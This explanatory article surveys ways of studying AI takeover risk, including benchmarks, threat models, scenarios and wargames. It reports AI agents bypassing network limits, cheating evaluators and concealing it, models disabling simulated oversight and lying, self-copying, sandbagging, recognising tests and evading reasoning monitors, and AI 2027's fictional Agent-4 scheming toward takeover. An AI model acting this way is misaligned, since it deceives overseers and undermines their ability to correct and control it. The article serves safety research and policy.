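# Scenario exercises and wargames as complements to benchmark tests of AI takeover risk

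## AI takeover and the ways of studying it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs and people cannot win it back. Founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, had worries of this kind, and governments and AI companies now address them too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that most leading developers now test new models for abilities that a takeover would require, such as deceiving the people who monitor them. Other researchers write scenarios, or run games in which people act out what companies, governments and the AI itself might do.

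### Takeover, disempowerment and loss of control

Suppose that AI systems run a country's cloud computing and much of its power grid, then lock out the operators and copy themselves to servers abroad. If engineers regain access within a week, the country has suffered a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acted for a time outside anyone's effective control. It would be a takeover if nobody ever regained access and the systems went on to decide who receives electricity and on what terms.

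Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer their future, whether sudden or gradual. A takeover always causes it, but it can also happen without one. For example, firms might hand their hiring and purchasing to AI systems because the systems are cheaper, and ministries might follow, until after thirty years elections no longer change anything important. People would have lost power without any AI system seizing it, and nobody could say exactly when it happened.

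Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace this slow version to work by Kulveit and others, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences under ordinary incentives. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI disrupted a population's food supply and caused it to collapse, people would lose control of something they badly need, though no AI would rule over them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues also hold that control has levels, so people may lose control of a lower-level matter while keeping control of the larger one.

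There is now a real example of loss of control, involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a United Nations brief of September 2026, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, but people stopped the activity, so it was nowhere near a takeover.

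Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The announcement of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which comes close to takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work and few options for containment remain. If an exercise's commissioning brief mentions "loss of control" without specifying whether people can still recover, some players may prepare for an outage and others for the end of human government.

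### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment of the subject. Governments called for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations advised them. The report makes no policy recommendations and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

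Bengio and colleagues found that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas. Experts were deeply divided about the risk. Some considered outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others considered them implausible, expecting either that AI systems would never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

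They do set out three conditions for an AI takeover. An AI system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control. It would also need a propensity to use them that way, meaning a tendency to do so when it has a choice. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources or smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a customer service chatbot doesn't have that opportunity.

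In early 2026, the evidence on the first two conditions came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Telling a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" invites such behaviour, so these results are better evidence of ability than of propensity. The models also tended to fail in basic ways or get caught. Bengio and colleagues stress that a real loss of control would require a system to use several abilities together, in sequence and over long periods, and they judged that the systems they reviewed could not do this.

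According to the same chapter, detailed threat modelling is still missing, and capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not understand, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Scenario writers and game designers work on much the same problem when they ask how separate abilities might combine once real institutions start to respond.

The team does not appear to have updated the 2026 edition since February, although it has sometimes published shorter updates between editions, such as Bengio's second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management. The newer statements come from the UN panel, a separate body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, according to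 the news outlet Rudaw. Its September brief went further, and Bengio said at its release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system rather than a laboratory.

The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. Bengio, speaking for himself a few days earlier, was blunter, telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

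None of this overturns the February finding under its own strict definition, because people regained control. But the evidence behind that finding, much of which was behaviour that researchers had elicited from models in artificial settings, is now dated. Bengio leads both bodies, so their agreement on the three conditions is weaker corroboration than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

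### Why takeover is hard to study

No AI takeover has happened, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate how often takeovers occur or what usually precedes them, as aviation regulators do with crashes. They also cannot stage one. A laboratory can test whether a model will disable a simulated overseer, but it cannot responsibly give a model control of a real power grid, and some models can now distinguish a test from real use.

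The larger difficulty is that the outcome depends on people as much as on the AI. A company that notices something odd in its systems may tell the government or wait. Its rivals may pause or continue, and an official with the authority to shut down a data centre may hesitate because hospitals rely on it. Testing the model more thoroughly does not show what any of them would do.

AI takeover resembles problems that other fields have faced, and it meets all the conditions for worthwhile role-play listed in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019). The paper takes three conditions from the policy scholar Parson: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the choices open to them are ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. It adds two from the forecasting researcher Armstrong,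 that large changes are likely and that the parties are in conflict.

Some evidence suggests that role-play can work. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other party's position. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers could check this because they knew how the conflicts had ended. AI takeover has no known outcome to check against, and one of the parties is an AI, a kind of actor that no player has ever been.

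### The methods and what they produce

Each method provides a different kind of information about the same risk, for example that an AI agent might copy itself out of its developer's reach.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two models on tasks that self-copying would involve. According to Bengio and colleagues, both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were mixed. A benchmark produces a score that others can reproduce and compare across models.

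A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities and opportunities. For the escaping agent, it would specify where the agent runs, which permissions it holds, how it gets past identity checks when it rents a server, and who might notice. Because the steps form a causal account, critics can challenge each step separately, and testers can use the account to decide which abilities to benchmark.

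A scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one way the future could go. AI 2027, a widely read example from 2025, is a story with dates, actors and turning points. Writing a scenario forces an author to say what happens next, including details that a threat model leaves out, such as how a president reacts. But a scenario covers only one of very many possible paths, and each detail that makes it more vivid also makes it less probable.

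In a tabletop exercise, the scenario's author hands control of the human characters to participants, who discuss and respond in assigned roles as a facilitator describes a developing situation. The exercise produces a record of their decisions and the reasons they gave. In one early game that Avin and colleagues describe, three players took the parts of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and sources whose confidence in the safety of a new human-level AI ranged from 25% to 75%. The players' choices are the part worth studying. The 17.1% should not be quoted as a forecast, because the facilitator determined both the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions.

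A wargame adds an opponent, and each side's choices change what happens next. In a red-team wargame, some of the players act as the adversary, which here usually means the AI. When moves conflict, someone must decide the outcome by rule, dice or judgement, which is called adjudication. The game again produces a record of decisions, but now the players are responding to each other. For example, the AI player tries to rent servers, the company revokes its credentials, and the AI player turns to a sympathetic employee. Whoever commissioned the game can learn from this record which defences a motivated opponent bypasses. A single playthrough, called a run, shows that someone thought of a sequence of moves, but not how likely that sequence is.

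Practitioners use these labels loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the same game a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game and a wargame. Asking whether anyone plays the adversary and who decides what the moves achieve is safer than relying on the name.

### Where scenarios and wargames came from

Scenario analysis dates from at least the 1960s, when Herman Kahn pioneered it as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with roots in military planning. It was meant to help decision-makers prepare for futures that were plausible but not especially likely. Businesses took up the method after the 1973 oil crisis. Royal Dutch Shell had already been using scenarios, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit the scenarios with helping the company come through the crisis far better than its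 competitors. Articles about Shell in the 1980s made scenario planning popular with managers. The case remains the method's best-known success, though one company's performance in one crisis is weak evidence that scenarios generally improve decisions.

Avin and colleagues trace wargames to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, where they were used to teach strategy without bloodshed. By the 1960s analysts were using them to explore nuclear catastrophe. In the 1990s RAND developed a format called "The Day After", which it applied first to nuclear proliferation, then to attacks on computer networks, and has since applied to AI. Participants face a future crisis, deal with its aftermath, and then return to the present to decide what a government should do now to prevent it. Role-plays about AI strategy came much later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the start of theirs to 2018, and by December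 2019 Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants each. In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, over four to eight turns that each represented a year or two. The games depended so heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world that the designers began to add fixed roles, a technology tree and dice, and the result grew into the game now called Intelligence Rising.

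## Finding what benchmark scores leave open

An exercise takes a facilitator, a written brief and a day from busy people, so whoever commissions one should first work out which questions existing test results already answer. Suppose a ministry asks whether an AI agent could escape from a national data centre and stay out of reach. Benchmarks can help show whether the agent has the skills, but the rest of the question needs other evidence.

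### What a passed or failed test proves

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the logic of testing for dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but most of the argument holds even for readers who don't share that view.

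If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into a server of that kind. This result sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but how far it carries over to other settings is less certain. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real attackers do not take their problems from a set, though, and a model may do considerably better in a real attack than in the test.

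Failing a benchmark proves much less than passing it. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out, and there is no principled way to tell which. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's memory). Google researchers then ran the same model, without retraining it, in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The model is long obsolete, but anyone who had taken the 5% as its limit would have underestimated it by a factor of fourteen.

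A model's failure on a test can be useful evidence when the worry is human misuse, because the testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they thought the evaluations of the time fell short of it. An AI acting for itself is a harder case, because it might use its abilities better than any tester could. It might also learn a missing skill from material it reads during the job.

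Many developers' safety policies also depend on milder "precursor" abilities showing up in tests before the dangerous ones do. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the two might be shorter than the interval between tests, or that a single advance might produce both at once. A developer that discovers a misuse risk after training could still decide not to release the model. But if the model itself is the threat, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

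Tests are weakest at measuring propensity. A model that expects to be tested for hacking could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the skill, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has invented. They can also set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model appears to have a chance to do harm unobserved. If the model does harm, testers learn something about its propensity, but if it doesn't, it may be well-behaved or it may have recognized the test.

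Finally, evaluators can test only for threats they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices a biological threat human experts miss. No benchmark would cover that threat, because nobody would have known to write one. A game can help somewhat, since a player whose only job is to beat the defenders will look for routes that a committee drawing up a test plan would not. But human players will not find an attack that no human can conceive of.

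Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can mark the latest point at which someone must act, and that waiting until then may be dangerous. They recommend outside audits, conservative limits on development, better security and continuous monitoring. They do not claim that exercises can make up for what evaluations miss.

### When the model recognises the test

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart described sandbagging and test recognition mostly as things a model might do. Evaluators now routinely see models reasoning about tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also shared incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

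A model can recognise a test and still fail to beat it. The safety lab Apollo Research gave the same model a sandbagging test, and according to the news site Forkast the model tried to game it but completely misjudged what the test was measuring in about 70% of the samples, so its strategies did not work. This is somewhat reassuring, but a more capable model may not make that error. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers that without a change of course future models in the series will always know when someone is testing them. OpenAI's finding points in that direction but does not establish it.

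GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misconduct fairly openly. METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, because the company had detected the incidents and passed them on. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct better, and a test before release cannot distinguish between the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

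A game cannot distinguish between them either, but it can show what a company does with a clean test result that half its own staff distrust. This is a realistic position to put players in. In some past games, the safety tests missed a misaligned AI.

### What a time horizon measures

In arguments about takeover, people quote METR's time horizon more often than any other benchmark result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results.

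In the usual form of that curve, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·ln t)))

where a reflects how capable the model is and b how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when a = b·ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The horizon for 80% success is shorter, because the curve has to be read further to the left.

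A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

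The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to mark the upper end of its ability, a problem known as benchmark saturation. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information,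 recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, runs with cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | METR |
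| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | about a work week | none in the press report | Faisal |

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a single evaluation. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The evaluation was therefore a poor measure of ability, though it produced useful evidence about propensity. That evidence should also be interpreted cautiously, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

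Outside analysts have checked how much of this depends on METR's choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is a reasonable guide to how fast events might move in a scenario, but a briefing that cites a single model's horizon should also give its range.

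The tasks also leave out most of what would make a takeover difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways the tasks differ from real work, which METR itself had acknowledged. A computer scores every task, few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes, and none involves another autonomous agent. An AI trying to escape its developer would face people working against it, and one bad move could expose it.

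Evidence from real workplaces suggests that these differences matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one part of METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real task on which their AI succeeds 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI, while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were several hours. Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure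 task length by different people's working times, and specialists work much faster in their own field than METR's contractors do on an unfamiliar task.

These results suggest that horizons overstate what a model could do against live opposition, but the GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that tests can also understate it. Nobody knows which error is larger for a takeover attempt.

### TakeOverBench and the 40-hour figure

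In January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to turn such scores into a measure of takeover risk. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, presented it as "a benchmark, but for AI takeover", though it is really a website that collects results from other people's benchmarks. It starts from nine dangerous capabilities in a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*:

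- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in a test)
- self-proliferation (copying itself and keeping the copies running).

The TakeOverBench website then links these capabilities to four takeover scenarios. In the first, AI uses weapons of mass destruction, which would require seven of the capabilities. In the second, it uses persuasion and manipulation, which would require six. In the third, AI improves itself beyond human control, which would require only AI development. In the fourth, AIs in powerful positions collude, using long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. According to TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, such scenarios become possible once AIs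 have the listed capabilities.

Some benchmarks are only weakly related to the capabilities they are used to measure. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*, in a version that appears to date from spring 2026, has nine entries, but only because it splits weapons into chemical and biological. It has no benchmark for deception. For political strategy, which it defines as the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use influence among many actors, it relies on ForecastBench, which tests the ability to predict events such as elections, a different skill from winning them. Several scores were also old. The 68% for self-proliferation belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody had updated it for 13 months. Otto acknowledges these gaps and says the site is meant to expose problems such as missing threat models and stale results.

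For long-horizon planning, the site uses METR's time horizon. A time horizon has no natural maximum, so the team had to choose a length to count as 100%, and they first chose 8 hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that METR did not consider 8 hours enough autonomy for a takeover and that its working lower bound was 40 hours. The team member who had gathered the data agreed that 8 was somewhat arbitrary, and the team changed the scale within a week.

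The score is the horizon divided by the reference length. A model with a 16-hour horizon scores 16/8, or 200%, on the 8-hour scale and 16/40, or 40%, on the 40-hour scale. Claude Opus 4.5's listed score of 12% corresponds to 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% before the change. Each model's ability is the same on both scales. The scales reflect different views of how much ability a takeover needs, which are part of the threat model. Measurement error also matters. With cheating counted as failure, the range for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from about 13% to 100% on the 40-hour scale. But even a perfect measurement would not settle how long a horizon should raise an alarm.

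The 40-hour figure is much less firm than its place on a chart suggests. Kwa traced it to METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three threats that report considered: AI that automates AI research, AI that replicates itself outside human control, and AI that sabotages its developer. When another commenter asked whether METR had an official view, Kwa conceded that "working lower bound" was perhaps too strong. He called 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication and for a tenfold speed-up of AI research, and said he didn't know the exact reasoning behind it. His own argument was that people can't start viable companies on plans that take only about a week of work. To do the equivalent while evading detection, an AI would need advantages of its own and would have to overcome weaknesses such as poor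 performance against adversaries.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, the best public models have roughly reached the 40-hour figure and would score around 100%. Otto had already said that 100% does not mean a takeover, because nobody knows what level of capability would make one possible. A commissioner should take the result as a reason to re-examine the threat model, starting with whether 40 hours was the right figure for the system in question.

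Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. A few hours' worth of skilled work might be enough for an agent to set up a hidden copy if it already holds administrator rights in a small firm's cloud account that nobody checks from one month to the next. If the agent has to earn money, rent servers under a false identity and survive for a year while its developer and the police look for it, 40 hours may be far too low a threshold. A 16-hour horizon would be alarming in the first case and much less so in the second, because people are watching more closely and respond differently.

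### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It combines test scores with evidence about how these companies use and monitor their models. Each company gave METR non-public information about this, as well as access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

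METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well it would withstand efforts to find and stop it. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). These categories correspond closely to the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report, but METR applied them to specific companies in a particular month.

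METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public evidence of real-world performance and the companies' accounts of their own use. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are the skills a hidden deployment would need most.

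METR assessed motive mainly from incidents found in public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, counts 44 incidents and says that 16% of apparent successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR also considered the incentives that training creates, but gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

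The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an attacker could disable or fool some of them. METR also drew on a red-team exercise in which one of its researchers played an AI agent inside Anthropic.

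METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

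This is much better evidence than a horizon on a chart. METR put an upper limit on what the agents could do, which Barnett and Thiergart had said test results alone could not justify. It could do so because it had also looked at monitoring, incidents and internal use. Caution is still warranted because any company could have left the process silently, and companies could redact material. METR says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the published report, whereas OpenAI did have that right over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to URIBurner, METR also left out ways in which AI might undermine human control indirectly, so the conclusion does not extend to gradual disempowerment.

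The most important words in the conclusion for someone planning an exercise are "active investigation" and "high-priority". METR judged what would happen if a company tried hard to find and stop a rogue deployment. Whether the company would try hard is a separate question. The first sign might be an odd log entry on a Friday evening in the week of a product launch, and an engineer would have to persuade someone senior to interrupt work the launch depends on. A game in which company staff play their own roles might show how that conversation goes.

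### Sorting the questions

A broad question such as "could an AI agent escape and stay free?" usually has to be split into parts before anyone can choose a method. One way to choose is to ask, for each part, whose behaviour would change the answer. If the answer depends only on the model's skill, a test is the right tool. A game is a poor substitute because an adjudicator usually decides whether a hack succeeds. If the answer depends on what the model chooses to do, the best sources are behavioural tests and records of real incidents, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

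When each step of a takeover looks feasible but nobody can explain how the steps would fit together, writing a scenario is the easiest way to find the missing links. It may show that the plan depends on a cloud provider failing to check an identity document for three weeks, which the provider can investigate without an exercise. An exercise is worth running when the answer depends on how several parties would react to one another, especially if they have never discussed the situation together. What the players do may then suggest a new test for benchmark developers to write.

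| What is in doubt | Example: an agent that might escape its developer's servers | Method | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the model rent a server and copy its own weights there? | Benchmark | After a failure, whether the model lacked the skill or the testers failed to bring it out |
| Tendency | Does it try to, when a task is hard and nobody seems to be watching? | Behavioural test, compared with incidents in real use | After good behaviour, whether the model had recognised the test |
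| Sequence | What would it have to do first, and at which points could someone still stop it? | Scenario | How likely this path is, and which other paths exist |
| Reactions of others | Would the company shut down a profitable service on incomplete evidence, and would its rivals and the government help? | Tabletop exercise or wargame | Whether the real decision-makers would do what the players did |

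## Writing a takeover scenario

A scenario writer has to turn a general worry, such as "an AI company might lose control of its models", into a sequence of events that other people can check. The work usually goes in this order, with a choice to make at each step:

1. Choose the outcome. A takeover, human extinction and a two-week loss of control need different stories, and this choice decides where the story stops.
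2. Fix the starting point. It can be today, or a later state such as a company that has just automated its programming. A later start saves work but leaves the events before it unexamined.
3. Choose a direction. The writer can work forward from the start, work backward from the outcome, or combine the main uncertainties and pick a few of the resulting worlds.
4. List the actors and what each one wants, knows and is free to do. This includes deciding how many advanced AIs there are and whether any has goals of its own.
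5. Write one period at a time. A period might be a year at first and a month once events speed up.
6. Pick a branch point, a decision that could plausibly go either way, and follow both paths.
7. Look for gaps. Reviewers, or players in an exercise, can challenge any event that an actor had no reason or no means to bring about.
8. Write down what each step depends on, so that others can test it.

The choice of direction strongly affects what the scenario is useful for. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 each took a different direction.

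### Forward from today: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, begins with the unreliable AI agents of that year and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until its systems surpass people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with three other forecasters, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The forecasters wrote one period at a time, and when they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started over. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

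Five research supplements support the story, covering computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once AI automates programming, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. The timelines supplement combines METR's time horizons with estimates of the gap between METR's tasks and real work. It forecasts when OpenBrain would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. For each later milestone, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then shortened that time based on how much AI would speed up the research. For example, a step that would take people four years would take about five months if AI made the work ten times faster.

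In the story, OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December. The forecasters treated this progress as taking roughly a year but thought it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Some passages are specific. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, a file of about 3 terabytes, in pieces from about 25 servers. At just under 1 gigabyte a second, each piece leaves the data centre in about two minutes. This detail gives a security engineer something definite to dispute. For example, if all 25 servers sent their pieces at once, they would use nearly a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which might well attract attention. In the story, a monitoring agent does notice the transfer, but the theft still succeeds.

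The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives a lower figure of "more than a dozen" exercises. Reviewers thanked there include Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, though reading a draft does not imply agreeing with it. The project's standard exercise starts in the story's April 2027, after OpenBrain has built its superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. Because players are given the technical forecast, such games can improve the account of how governments and companies react, but not the forecast itself.

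By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 has come to treat its written instructions as an annoying constraint, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team has only circumstantial evidence against it. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, almost as if Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and government officials join company leaders on an oversight committee. The leading Chinese company is two months behind.

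The story branches at the committee's decision. In the AI Futures Project's Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and ensures that none appears. By December it is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. Because America is winning, the president refuses China's offer of unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and humanity does not survive.

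In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies in this ending accept less capable AIs that reason in English, so people and simpler AIs can monitor them. The monitored AIs never manage to coordinate a plot, and they invent good alignment techniques (ways of giving an AI the goals its developers intend) while people are still in charge.

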